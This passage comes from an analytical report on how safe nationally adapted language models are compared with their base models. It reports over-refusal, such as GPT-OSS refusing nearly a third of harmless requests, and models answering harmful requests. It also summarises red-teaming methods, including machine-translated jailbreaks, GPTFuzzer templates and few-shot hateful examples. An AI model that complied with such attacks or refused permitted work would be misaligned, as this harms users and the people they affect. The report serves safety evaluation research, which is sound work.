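Chae and colleagues write that both adapted models complied about two to three times as often as Llama3-8B, but their own counts give 2.2 times for Typhoon and 4.5 times for the Nordic model. The Nordic model also answered half of the plain requests, while Llama3-8B answered none. If those two models were equally safe, a gap that wide would occur by chance about one time in 30. Typhoon failed on only one plain request, which is almost no evidence that it is less safe than Llama3-8B.

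The 750 answers per model carry much less information than answers to 750 different requests would. A model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb in one jailbreak will probably refuse in many of the others. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of answers (750), m is the number of answers per request (75) and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same request. Chae and colleagues do not report ρ. If it were 0.2, the 750 answers would give about as much information as 47 independent ones. The 95 percent interval would then be about 1 to 35 points for the gap between Typhoon and Llama3-8B, and about 39 to 72 points for the Nordic model's gap. Both models faced the same prompts, which should narrow these intervals somewhat. The Nordic gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the true Typhoon gap might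 be much smaller than the measured one.

The test has other limits. All 75 jailbreaks come from GPTFuzzer, an old public collection, and Chae and colleagues acknowledge that other methods might have changed the ranking. They list the requests only in English, so the results are probably weak evidence about refusals in Thai or Norwegian. They do not explain how they decided which answers were harmful. Two of the ten requests ask for essays defending colonialism and slavery, and these account for 150 of the 750 answers. A model that wrote only these essays could score 20 percent without helping anyone commit a crime. Typhoon also ran with a software library's default sampling settings, while Llama3-8B and the Nordic model ran at the same temperature.

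The comparison also depends on what each model started from. AI Sweden started from Meta's pretrained base, so the Nordic model's 70.8 percent mostly reflects how little its short instruction training taught it to refuse.

The version of Typhoon that Chae and colleagues tested, Typhoon 1.5X, is a merge of two models, though they describe it as the result of continued pretraining from Llama3-8B. Its developer, SCB 10X, merged the weights of Typhoon 1.5 8B, an earlier Thai adaptation of Llama 3, with those of Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct. It wanted to combine the Thai ability of the first with the "human alignment" of the second. SCB 10X gave the Thai model a larger share in the upper layers, which it had found to matter most for accurate Thai answers. The model card gives exam, conversation and instruction-following scores but no safety results.

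It is unclear whether the Thai model used in the merge would have refused any requests on its own. SCB 10X publishes a pretrained-only version of Typhoon 1.5 8B, but the conversation scores on the 1.5X model card suggest that the merge used an instruct version. Either way, some of Meta's safety training went directly into the merged model.

This makes Typhoon a rare check on the untested claim by Zamir and colleagues that merging with an instruct model preserves that model's safety behaviour. Typhoon did about as well as Meta's model on plain requests but complied about twice as often under jailbreaks. Perhaps merging preserves enough safety training for plain requests but not enough to resist jailbreaks, though ten requests are weak evidence for that.

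Llama 3 is also an unusually demanding comparison. Of the nine models Chae and colleagues tested, the two from Meta had the lowest jailbreak rates, with the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 at 14.5 percent. None of the other seven scored below 32 percent. Larger size did not help much among those seven. Alibaba's 72-billion-weight Qwen2 was jailbroken in 61.5 percent of cases, almost twice as often as the smaller Qwen2-7B. Ministral-8B, which Mistral AI did not build from Llama, did slightly worse than the Nordic model. Typhoon, at 34 percent, did about as well as Qwen2-7B and LG's small model. A Thai agency that picked Typhoon over Llama 3 would have lost some resistance to these jailbreaks, but it would have lost about as much by picking Qwen2-7B.

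### Ten models in Indonesian

In *IndoSafety*, Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test with plain requests instead of jailbreaks. They began by putting 1,472 requests from English safety datasets through Google Translate. They rated a sample of 100 and found that some translations read badly and others mentioned people and things foreign to Indonesia. A native speaker then edited the whole set, replacing, for example, the American social security number with the Indonesian identity number.

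The team wrote another 321 requests by hand on subjects such as Indonesian religions, ethnic groups and history. They then used a language model, QwQ-32B, to generate more in the same style, and after manual checks this part had 1,042 requests. Azmi and colleagues had considered using GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, but both models' safety filters blocked the task. The full set of 2,514 requests therefore combines a translated test with a locally written one.

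From this set, the team drew 500 requests and produced parallel versions in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Software made the first drafts and native speakers corrected them. The other 2,014 requests serve as a second test, in formal Indonesian only.

GPT-4o judged each answer using two or three yes-or-no questions in Indonesian for that kind of harm, and a single yes made the answer unsafe. Some of these questions have little to do with refusal. A correct answer about medicine can fail because the subject is best left to a doctor, and an answer about a disputed historical event can fail because it gives only one side. The study's unsafe-answer rate therefore mixes failures to refuse with errors and lack of caution. GPT-4o agreed closely with human annotators on 200 prompts in formal and colloquial Indonesian, but it was also one of the models tested, and Azmi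 and colleagues warn that it may favour its own answers.

The ten models included four from regional projects: SahabatAI from Indonesia, and Sailor2, SeaLLMs-v3 and SEA-LION-v3, which cover Southeast Asia. The other six were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Azmi and colleagues left out two more Indonesian models, Cendol and Komodo, because they responded too poorly to evaluate. The results for the four more capable regional models may therefore not hold for weaker ones.

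Azmi and colleagues ranked these models but did not pair the regional models with their base models or state what those were. SahabatAI's full name, gemma2-9b-cpt-sahabatai-v1-instruct, suggests that it was built from Gemma 2 through continued pretraining ("cpt"). Sailor2 and SeaLLMs-v3 probably come from the Qwen family, but SeaLLMs-v3 may well come from the older Qwen2 rather than the Qwen2.5 in this test.

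It is unclear which SEA-LION model the team used. A footnote lists Llama-SEA-LION-v3-8B-IT, which would be based on Llama 3.1, but the tables list SEA-LION-v3-9B. That label suggests Gemma 2, which has a nine-billion-parameter version, while Llama 3.1 does not. The table below therefore compares SEA-LION with both. Each cell gives the percentage of unsafe answers from the comparison model, then from the regional model.

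| Regional model | Nearest tested model | Formal Indonesian, 500 requests | Formal Indonesian, other 2,014 requests | Malicious uses and information hazards, 211 of the 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SahabatAI 9B | Gemma 2 9B | 4.4 → 13.6 | 5.2 → 19.3 | 1.9 → 4.7 |
| Sailor2 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | 15.0 → 40.2 | 21.1 → 36.7 | 3.3 → 35.5 |
| SeaLLMs-v3 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | 15.0 → 7.2 | 21.1 → 8.5 | 3.3 → 1.9 |
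| SEA-LION-v3, if Llama | Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 → 11.0 | 24.4 → 13.3 | 6.6 → 3.3 |
| SEA-LION-v3, if Gemma | Gemma 2 9B | 4.4 → 11.0 | 5.2 → 13.3 | 1.9 → 3.3 |

With 500 requests, the gaps in the third column have a margin of error of roughly 3 to 5 points either way. All of them are larger than that, and the larger test shows the same direction every time. But for SEA-LION, the direction depends on which version the team ran. Its rate of unsafe answers was nearly 9 points lower than its relative's if the team ran the Llama version, but nearly 7 points higher if they ran a Gemma version.

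The last column is calculated from the rates for two of the study's six risk areas. One covers requests for help with illegal or unethical acts and disinformation, and the other covers requests that could expose private or sensitive information. People usually have such requests in mind when they ask whether a chatbot refuses. SahabatAI, SeaLLMs-v3 and SEA-LION all gave unsafe answers to fewer than 5 percent of them. Only Sailor2 stands out, with unsafe answers to more than one in three.

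SahabatAI and Sailor2 therefore fail in different ways, although both look worse than their relatives overall. SahabatAI gave 46 more unsafe answers than Gemma 2 on the 500 requests. Of these, 22 concerned specifically Indonesian subjects, 9 concerned misinformation, and only 6 involved malicious uses. It seems mostly to have given careless answers about Indonesian life, perhaps because it could say more about it than Gemma 2 could. Sailor2 gave 126 more unsafe answers than Qwen2.5, 68 of them in the two areas in the last column, and seems not to have refused.

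The study does not compare national models with their base models in the regional languages that SahabatAI is meant to serve. Azmi and colleagues excluded languages that a model does not support, so they tested Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 only in formal and colloquial Indonesian. SahabatAI's unsafe-answer rate was 26.6 percent in Javanese and 34.8 percent in Sundanese, against 13.6 percent in formal Indonesian. GPT-4o's rates were 11.0 percent in Javanese and 11.6 percent in Sundanese, so lower rates are possible, but the study does not show whether Gemma 2 would have done better or worse than SahabatAI in Sundanese.

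### Why the results point in opposite directions

One reason is how safe each base model already was. Gemma 2 had the lowest unsafe-answer rate of all ten models in formal Indonesian, so any model built on it had much more room to get worse than to improve. SahabatAI's rate of 13.6 percent would have been a slight improvement on Qwen2.5-7B and a clear one on Llama 3.1. The same applies to the Llama 3 comparison, since Typhoon would look unremarkable next to almost any other company's model.

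This can't explain why Sailor2 and SeaLLMs-v3 ended up 33 points apart, since they presumably come from the same model family. Most of the difference must have come from something the two projects did, most likely their choice of instruction and safety data. If both started from pretrained bases, each project had to teach its model to refuse, and one did so much more thoroughly. Azmi and colleagues later cut Sailor2's unsafe-answer rate sharply by briefly training it on safe answers, which is consistent with the model having seen too few of them before.

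The length of the answers also seems to matter. In formal Indonesian, SeaLLMs-v3 wrote 337 characters on average, Qwen2.5-7B wrote 683 and Sailor2 wrote 2,154. Because one yes from the judge makes the whole answer unsafe, a longer answer has more chances to fail. Suppose that every 337 characters carry the same 7.2 percent risk of failure that SeaLLMs-v3 showed. The expected rate for an answer of c characters is then

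1 − (1 − 0.072)^(c/337)

This gives 14 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 38 percent for Sailor2, remarkably close to the actual 15.0 and 40.2 percent.

The match is partly a coincidence, since Gemma 2 wrote slightly longer answers than Llama 3.1 but had less than a quarter of its unsafe-answer rate, and SahabatAI wrote about half as much as Gemma 2 but had a higher unsafe-answer rate. Refusing less may also make a model's answers longer on average, because refusals tend to be short. On the requests about malicious uses and information hazards, the same calculation predicts an unsafe-answer rate of less than 12 percent for Sailor2, a third of its actual rate. So length may explain much of the gap on misinformation and similar subjects, but Sailor2 also failed to refuse some requests it should have refused.

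A model's fluency in the test language can raise or lower its measured refusal rate. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports an example in Hausa, a major language of Nigeria and Niger. Before any fine-tuning, the model was scored as refusing all 500 harmful Hausa requests, but it was also unhelpful on 74.4 percent of harmless ones. The researchers read its answers and found that it often did not engage with the request at all, so its apparent safety came largely from weak Hausa.

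A simple formula separates the effects of fluency and refusal. Let f be the share of replies that make sense and r the share of those that are refusals. If nonsense is harmless and every sensible reply that isn't a refusal is unsafe, the unsafe-answer rate is

U = f × (1 − r)

In an invented example, a starting model responds coherently to 25 percent of harmful requests and refuses in 40 percent of those cases, so its unsafe-answer rate is 0.25 × 0.6, or 15 percent. An adapted model responds coherently 95 percent of the time and refuses in 70 percent of those cases, so its rate is 0.95 × 0.3, or 28.5 percent. The adapted model refuses far more reliably but still gives nearly twice as many unsafe answers. The increase is real for users, because they can now get harmful help in their own language. But the adaptation did not weaken the model's refusals, and going back to the old training recipe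 would not help.

Fluency probably matters less in the comparisons above. Gemma 2's answers in formal Indonesian averaged about 1,000 characters, so short or missing answers don't explain its low rate. In the English test, the Nordic model's lower fluency would, if anything, have made it look safer. Native English speakers rated its fluency 3.3 out of 5, against 4.2 for both Llama3-8B and Typhoon, yet it gave by far the most harmful answers of the three.

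### Other regions

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), by a team that includes AI Singapore staff, tests whether models recognise harm, not whether they refuse. Models sorted requests and answers into safe and harmful ones, in English and seven Southeast Asian languages, and were scored by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 100 is perfect. Google's Gemma 3 27B averaged 83.8 on requests and 75.0 on answers. AI Singapore's Gemma-SEA-LION-v4-27B, apparently an adaptation of it, averaged 84.2 and 75.7. On ordinary harmful requests in Southeast Asian languages, Gemma scored 87.5 and the SEA-LION model 88.5. The adaptation evidently did not damage the model's ability to recognise harm. Recognising harm does not guarantee a refusal, since Aziz and colleagues found that a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

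The research institute INSAIT built BgGPT, Bulgaria's national model, by continued pretraining and instruction training of Google's Gemma 2. In *Schützen* (2026), the three sizes of BgGPT gave safe answers to between 98.4 and 99.6 percent of 3,978 Bulgarian prompts, and the largest ranked second in Bulgarian, behind Claude 3.7. *Schützen* did not test Gemma 2 itself, so these results don't show whether BgGPT is more or less safe than the model it was built from, even though they look like the opposite of the result for SahabatAI, which comes from the same Gemma 2 family.

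The scores are also less impressive than they look. About a quarter of the prompts are harmless and merely contain alarming words, which makes a high score easier to reach. The bigger problem is the guard model that judged the answers, Llama-Guard-3-8B. On 1,462 Bulgarian answers that people had also labelled, its labels matched theirs 88.1 percent of the time, which the researchers describe as strong agreement. But its recall, averaged over safe and unsafe answers, was only 52.5 percent, and labelling every answer safe would give 50 percent.

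The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that people considered about 11 percent of these answers unsafe, and that the judge caught only about 7 percent of those. The true unsafe-answer rates could therefore be several times higher than the reported ones, for BgGPT and for every other model in the ranking. Running Gemma 2 on the same prompts and using a better judge would allow a proper paired comparison with BgGPT. This would take little effort because Google publishes Gemma 2's weights.

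How a test scores careful answers can also create or remove a gap between two models. *Jais 2* (2026), which presents a family of Arabic-centred models, describes a scoring problem with an existing Arabic safety test on subjects such as governance, human rights and disputed history. The developers repeated the original set-up with GPT-4o as the judge, read a random sample of the answers and concluded that the judge had marked many acceptable ones as unsafe. One of the judging questions asked whether the model had refused to answer, and the developers reworded it so that an unbiased answer that attacks nobody would also pass.

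If a starting model refuses to discuss Arab politics and the adapted model discusses it evenly, the adapted model counts as less safe under the old question but not under the new one. A fair comparison must use the same version of the question for both models, but the size of the loss still depends on which version the testers chose.

For Indian languages, *IndicSafe* (2026) suggests how much the choice of starting model could matter. It tested ten models in 12 South Asian languages with 6,000 prompts about local subjects. Overall, 18.7 percent of answers were unsafe and 18.4 percent were refusals. Meta's Llama 4 gave safe answers 79 percent of the time, while the Qwen model gave unsafe ones 49.5 percent of the time and the Mistral model 45.5 percent. A project that adapted the Qwen or Mistral model for Hindi or Tamil could halve its rate of unsafe answers and still release a model that answers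 more than a fifth of such prompts unsafely.

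## Does refusal learned in English carry over to other languages?

Refusal behavior learned mainly in English usually carries over partly to other languages, to an extent that varies widely between models. A national project that starts from an instruct model therefore begins, before any training of its own, with a model that may refuse far less often in, say, Slovenian or Tajik than in English.

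### Translation as a jailbreak in 2023

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated 520 harmful English requests into 12 languages with Google Translate, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the answers back. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to about 1 percent of the requests in English, 53 percent in Zulu and 43 percent in Scots Gaelic. The rate was much lower in languages with plenty of text online, at 6.5 percent in Hindi and 0.6 percent in Italian.

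The paper's best-known figure, 79 percent, counts a request as successful if it drew a harmful answer in at least one of four languages: Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani. It describes a persistent attacker with a translation program, not the experience of a Zulu speaker. If failures in the four languages had been independent, the combined rate would have been

1 − (0.469 × 0.569 × 0.712 × 0.840) = 84 percent

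This is close to the actual figure, so GPT-4 was not just failing on the same few weak requests in every language.

For *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), Deng, Zhang and colleagues had native speakers translate 315 harmful requests into nine languages. ChatGPT and GPT-4 each gave unsafe answers to fewer than 1 percent of the requests in English. In Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, the three languages with the least text online, ChatGPT averaged 14.9 percent and GPT-4 averaged 10.2 percent, about three times their rates in Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. Language mattered less when Deng and colleagues added a popular English jailbreak prompt. ChatGPT then gave unsafe answers to 72 percent of the English requests and 81 percent of the translated ones.

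### The gap now runs in both directions

*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) reports that single translated requests have become mostly ineffective at bypassing refusals in the commercial models it tested. Results are more mixed for open models, which national projects can adapt.

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested eight open models with 200 harmful requests in 60 languages. Asking a model to translate a harmful request can itself trigger a refusal, so they first had Google's Gemma 4 replace the harmful words with blanks. Gemma then translated the harmless remainder and filled the blanks with harmful words in the target language. For a localized version, it used real groups, institutions or events from the local culture, and for a harmless version, it used innocent words. These are the results in percent:

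| Model | Unsafe answers, original English | Unsafe answers, translated | Unsafe answers, localized | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B (Alibaba) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 31.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B (Google) | 6.5 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B (Allen Institute for AI) | 0.0 | 13.7 | 11.9 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (Meta) | 13.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
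| Apertus-8B (Switzerland) | 8.5 | 10.1 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Apertus-70B (Switzerland) | 8.5 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B (Switzerland) | 0.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 25.1 |

A team choosing a starting model by its English safety results would rank Olmo joint first and Llama last, but in translation Olmo gave unsafe answers more than twice as often as Llama. Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS gave unsafe answers less than 1 percent of the time both in English and in translation, so a project can avoid much of the gap between languages by choosing a different starting model.

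The English and translated columns differ in more than language, because the translated requests contain harmful words, and sometimes phrasing, that the English originals don't. The English column also covers only 200 requests, so the margin of error is about 5 points either way for Llama's rate and about 3 for Gemma's. Gemma's apparent improvement in translation could therefore be chance. In a second test, with 500 requests in 44 languages, Gemma's rate rose from 0.8 percent in English to 3.2 percent in translation. Olmo again did much worse in translation (2.8 to 10.7 percent), and Llama did slightly better (6.7 to 5.6 percent), though Llama's difference could be chance.

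GPT-OSS achieved its low rate partly by refusing often, including nearly a third of the harmless requests in the first test and 45.1 percent in the second. Some of these refusals may be reasonable, since human raters agreed with only 65 percent of the "harmless" labels they checked. But Qwen3.5 refused only 3.5 and 17.0 percent of the same requests, which suggests that a model doesn't have to refuse as much as GPT-OSS to be safe in 60 languages.

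Choosing Qwen based on this table would still require care, because other versions may behave differently. In *IndicSafe*, a Qwen model gave unsafe answers to about half of the prompts in South Asian languages. An average over 60 languages can also hide a bad result in the one language that matters to a project.

Localized requests produced unsafe answers less often than translated ones for most models in the table, but more often for Apertus-8B. The two versions also exposed different weaknesses. When Neuwinger and colleagues kept the wording fixed and changed only the names, local and generic names caused failures about equally often, but fewer than half of the harmful behaviours that caused a failure with either version did so with both.

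Commercial models show the same variety. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) reran the 315 requests from Deng and colleagues on 61 configurations of models from five companies, trying each request ten times. OpenAI's models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, two of the languages with the least text online. But 22 configurations gave unsafe answers most often in English. xAI's Grok models gave unsafe answers an average of 22.0 percent of the time in English and 12.3 percent in Bengali. The count of 22 somewhat overstates how common this pattern is, because Zhang and colleagues ran the same models at several sampling settings, and 16 of the 22 configurations are Grok.

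### Hateful posts in Singapore's languages

All of these tests cover many kinds of harm. Results for a single kind can look quite different, as they did in Singapore, where people speak English, Chinese, Malay, Tamil and Singlish, a local creole based on English. Hu, Hee and colleagues (2025), in *Toxicity Red-Teaming*, gave six models hateful statements in these languages and asked for an engaging social media post with the same meaning. The table gives the percentage of requests that produced a hateful post:

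| Model | English | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEA-LION-v2 | 10.2 | 17.6 | 23.3 | 28.2 | 33.8 |
| SeaLLM-v3-7B | 9.4 | 59.6 | 42.8 | 39.0 | 36.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.2 | 54.3 | 75.3 | 69.6 | 57.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1 | 36.3 | 4.6 | 9.0 | 36.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 11.9 | 57.1 | 53.5 | 49.5 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.5 | 32.2 | 15.0 | 15.6 | 45.0 |

Every model did worse in each of the other languages than in English. Qwen2.5 wrote hateful posts for 0.1 percent of requests in English but 36 percent in Singlish, although Singlish shares much of its vocabulary with English. The tests differed between languages, with the number of statements ranging from 1,581 in Malay to 2,563 in English. That could explain some of the smaller differences in results, but hardly Qwen2.5's increase in Singlish.

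Regional training did not have a consistent effect. SEA-LION wrote fewer hateful posts than Llama 3.1 in all five languages. SeaLLM wrote more than Qwen2.5 in four of them and about as many in Tamil, even though it gave half as many unsafe answers as Qwen2.5 in the Indonesian test by Azmi and colleagues. A regional model can evidently be safer than a related model on one kind of harm and less safe on another. These comparisons do not measure how much safety either regional model lost in training, because Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 are probably not the exact models they were built from.

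Hu and colleagues also had the models reply to hateful statements in a conversation. SEA-LION gave hateful replies at most about 1 percent of the time in any language. When the prompt included two examples of hateful replies, its rate rose to 8.8 percent in English, 58.4 percent in Tamil and 61.5 percent in Chinese, an increase that a test with plain requests would have missed. GPT-4o mini judged the replies and was also one of the six models tested, so its own low scores are somewhat suspect.

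### Korean wording and Korean settings

Translating a request changes its language but keeps its American names and places. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) varied language and setting separately. The team, from the data company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, collected 1,235 harmful requests about weapons, political violence, crime and sensitive military information. For the 670 requests that referred to particular places or institutions, native Korean speakers prepared four versions, combining English or Korean wording with an American or Korean setting. The other 565 needed only an English and a Korean version.

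Each request came with up to seven yes-or-no questions about harmful details in the answer. More dangerous details carried a weight of 2 or 3 instead of 1, and a refusal scored zero:

score = 100 × (total weight of harmful details present) / (total weight of all details on the list)

On requests without local references, Korean wording lowered the average score for 12 of the 14 models, all except Qwen3 and Gemini 3 Pro. The drop averaged about 10 points and was 28 for Mistral Large 3. Moving the setting from the United States to Korea lowered scores by roughly another 4 points.

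These requests contained jailbreaks such as role play and emotional appeals, which the writers had refined in English against American models. A jailbreak that depends on exact English wording may stop working in Korean. To check, Lee and colleagues removed the jailbreaks and sent versions of one or two sentences. The average difference between English and Korean shrank to less than 1 point, but this average combines opposite results. Five closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google complied with harmful requests 4.5 points less often in Korean, while five open models from other companies, including Llama 4 and Qwen3, complied 6.0 points more often.

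A Korean team must choose its starting model from open models, so the second result is the relevant one. Models developed in Korea did better on the plain requests. HyperCLOVA X complied 15.0 points less often in Korean than in English, and Kanana 2 did so 7.1 points less often. K-EXAONE and Solar Open showed almost no difference between the two languages.

Part of the improvement in Korean comes from general caution. Models also refused more of the harmless requests in Korean, in some cases about twice as many. But when Lee and colleagues excluded refusals, 12 of the 14 models still gave less harmful answers to the jailbreak versions in Korean. Those models may have withheld harmful details, or they may just have written less useful Korean.

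### Why refusals carry over, and why they fade

Refusals learned in English can carry over because a model shares some concepts across languages. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that the refusal direction computed from English activations also controls refusals in other languages, as long as the model already refuses reliably in them. Where that holds, teaching a model to refuse in English changes a mechanism it also uses for requests in German or Thai.

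Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested this in languages with much less text. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct complied with 4.9 percent of harmful requests in English, 24.7 percent in Belarusian, 61.5 percent in Yoruba, 87.9 percent in Bashkir and 92.0 percent in Tajik. Ivanova also measured how well the model's activations separated harmful from harmless requests, using a silhouette score, which is 1 for two perfectly distinct groups and about 0 for overlapping ones. The score was 0.356 for English, 0.169 for Belarusian, 0.085 for Yoruba, 0.046 for Bashkir and 0.065 for Tajik.

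The model therefore refused least in the languages where it barely distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Strengthening the English refusal direction cut compliance to 1 percent in Belarusian, but only to 41 percent in Bashkir and 43 percent in Tajik. Some of the shared mechanism works even in Tajik, but Tajik requests activate it too weakly. Aziz and colleagues found a similar pattern in other languages with little text.

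These compliance rates probably overstate the danger, because they count every answer that is not a refusal, including nonsense. In Belarusian, about 16 percent of requests drew a harmful answer, while the compliance rate was 24.7 percent. The study also covers only one model, and the people checking the translations relied on Russian, Turkish and Farsi rather than native knowledge of the three new languages.

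Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested transfer more directly in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They took Llama models from which other developers had removed the refusals, trained them to refuse in one language, and tested them in others. For the eight-billion-parameter model, 2,889 English training pairs cut the unsafe-answer rate in Slovenian from 58.2 to 2.1 percent. The same number of Slovenian pairs did only slightly better, cutting it to 1.6 percent. In Latvian, English pairs worked slightly better than Latvian ones.

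The larger version, with 70 billion weights, benefited less. English training brought its unsafe-answer rate close to zero in English but left it at 19.8 percent in Slovenian and 13.5 percent in Slovak. Training in all 12 languages of the study reduced these rates to 1.5 and 0.7 percent, although this training also used 12 times as many examples. Surprisingly, the smaller model did better, perhaps partly because it often switched languages. After English-only training, the share of its answers in the user's own language fell by nearly 40 percent in Slovenian, Slovak, Czech and German, so a Slovenian user might get a refusal in English. GPT-OSS almost always gives the same short English refusal, whatever language the user writes in.

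Llama could once refuse in several languages, so these experiments may show how easily English examples restore refusals rather than how well they teach new ones. Still, Neuwinger and colleagues also saw improvements in languages missing from their training data, which suggests that teams can get some benefit without examples in every language.

With its refusals intact, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave unsafe answers to 0.6 percent of requests in English, 2.3 percent in Polish, 33.7 percent in Slovenian and 34.6 percent in Latvian. The 70-billion-parameter version stayed below 8 percent in all 12 languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues generated the requests separately in each language, so the sets may not be equally hard. But a Latvian team that built on the smaller model would probably start with a serious safety problem, even if its own training did no damage.

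Safety data are scarce outside the major languages. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 papers and found that 89.7 percent of their datasets included at least one of the world's best-resourced languages, while only 7.7 percent included one from the group with almost no digital text. The review covers published datasets, so companies may have more data in private. Scarcity also cannot explain why Grok and Llama 3.3 did worse in English, where safety data are most plentiful.

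Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the possible causes statistically. They modelled the probability that model j answers request i safely in language L as

P(safe) = σ(α_i [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The first bracket describes the model: θ is its general tendency to answer safely and δ is how much this changes in the language. The second describes the difficulty: β is how hard the request is in English, γ is how much harder requests are in that language generally, and τ is any extra difficulty of this particular request in that language. The factor α measures how well the request distinguishes safer models from less safe ones.

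The extra difficulty τ tended to be highest for requests about theft, weapons and other physical harm. Poor translation explained only about 1 percent of the variation in τ, though it caused some extreme cases, such as one where "hot-wire a car" became warming a car. Native speakers looked at 30 extreme cases with perfect translations and found a cultural mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American institution or a phrase that sounded less threatening in the other language. None of this explains the Grok result, and Zhang and colleagues offer no mechanism for it.

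### Answers that are safe because the model did not understand

The model tested in Hausa looked safe largely because its Hausa was weak, and GPT-4's results from 2023 show how large this effect can be. Yong and colleagues put answers that were neither harmful nor refusals into a separate "unclear" group. Some were gibberish. In others, GPT-4 translated the request instead of answering it, or took a request for a hacking script to be about a theatre play. Converting their percentages back into counts out of 520 gives:

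| Language | Harmful | Refused | Unclear | Harmful share of all answers | Harmful share of clear answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 5 | 515 | 0 | 1% | 1% |
| Scots Gaelic | 224 | 235 | 61 | 43% | 49% |
| Zulu | 276 | 89 | 155 | 53% | 76% |
| Hmong | 150 | 24 | 346 | 29% | 86% |

GPT-4 refused fewer than 5 percent of the requests in Hmong, and when it gave a clear answer, that answer was harmful 86 percent of the time. But most of its Hmong answers were unclear, and a judge that can only label answers safe or unsafe would probably count those as safe along with the refusals, for a total of 71 percent. As a result, GPT-4 looks much safer in Hmong than in Zulu by the usual unsafe-answer rate.

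If a project taught this model good Hmong without changing its refusals, the 346 unclear answers would become either harmful answers or refusals. The unsafe-answer rate could then be anywhere from its current 29 percent (150/520), if all of them became refusals, to 95 percent (496/520), if all became harmful answers. If they split in the same proportion as the existing clear answers, the rate would be 86 percent, an apparent safety loss of 57 points.

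Some of GPT-4's unclear answers may have come from Google Translate garbling the requests, and Yong and colleagues did not check how often this happened. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* suggests that translation quality can matter a great deal, since replacing machine translations with human ones roughly quadrupled the jailbreak rate in isiZulu, though it raised the rate by only about 12 percent in isiXhosa.

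Incomprehension seems to be a smaller problem for the strongest recent models. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the Grok models looked safer in other languages only because they had misunderstood the requests. The models had misunderstood the request in 2.2 percent of answers, and correcting for this changed the unsafe-answer rate by less than 1 percent. It would be risky to assume the same of the smaller open models that many national projects start from. Neuwinger and colleagues counted only answers that complied with a harmful request, so some of Llama's improvement on translated requests could come from useless answers.

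## What safety training do projects do when they build the model themselves?

A team that trains a model from scratch must decide how thoroughly to teach it to refuse harmful requests. The developers of Switzerland's Apertus chose not to make their first version resist jailbreaks. LG, which built K-EXAONE with support from the South Korean government, wrote a safety test covering 226 areas of risk.

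Apertus is unusually easy to study because its developers published the training data and code along with the weights. The universities ETH Zurich and EPFL released the first version together with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025, in two sizes with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages.

### Why the Apertus team left jailbreaks to filters

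In *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) say they did not try to make their model, Apertus, resistant to jailbreaks. Their main reason is that anyone who downloads an open model can train its refusals away, so refusals cannot keep dangerous knowledge from a determined person. They also argue that a very cautious model is less useful, and that some harmful uses cannot be blocked without blocking legitimate ones too. They conclude that whoever runs a product built on Apertus must stop jailbreaks with filters. Their own precautions began with removing toxic text and personal information from the pretraining data.

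The argument about retraining is convincing when people run their own copy of the model. It is weaker for a public chatbot, whose users cannot retrain the model but can paste in a jailbreak they found online. The argument would also apply to ordinary refusals, which the team did teach.

The team tested Apertus and other models on HarmBench, an English collection of harmful requests about subjects such as weapons, cybercrime, misinformation and copyright. The table gives unsafe-answer rates, in percent, for plain requests and for jailbreaks written by people:

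| Model | Plain requests | Jailbreaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus 8B (Switzerland) | 16.2 | 39.0 |
| Apertus 70B (Switzerland) | 10.3 | 36.2 |
| EuroLLM 9B (European Union) | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| ALLaM 7B (Saudi Arabia) | 2.8 | 7.9 |
| Salamandra 7B (Spain) | 10.3 | 15.4 |
| Minerva 7B (Italy) | 23.8 | 35.9 |
| Teuken 7B (Germany) | 53.3 | 43.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 18.8 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3 8B (Alibaba) | 10.3 | 17.4 |

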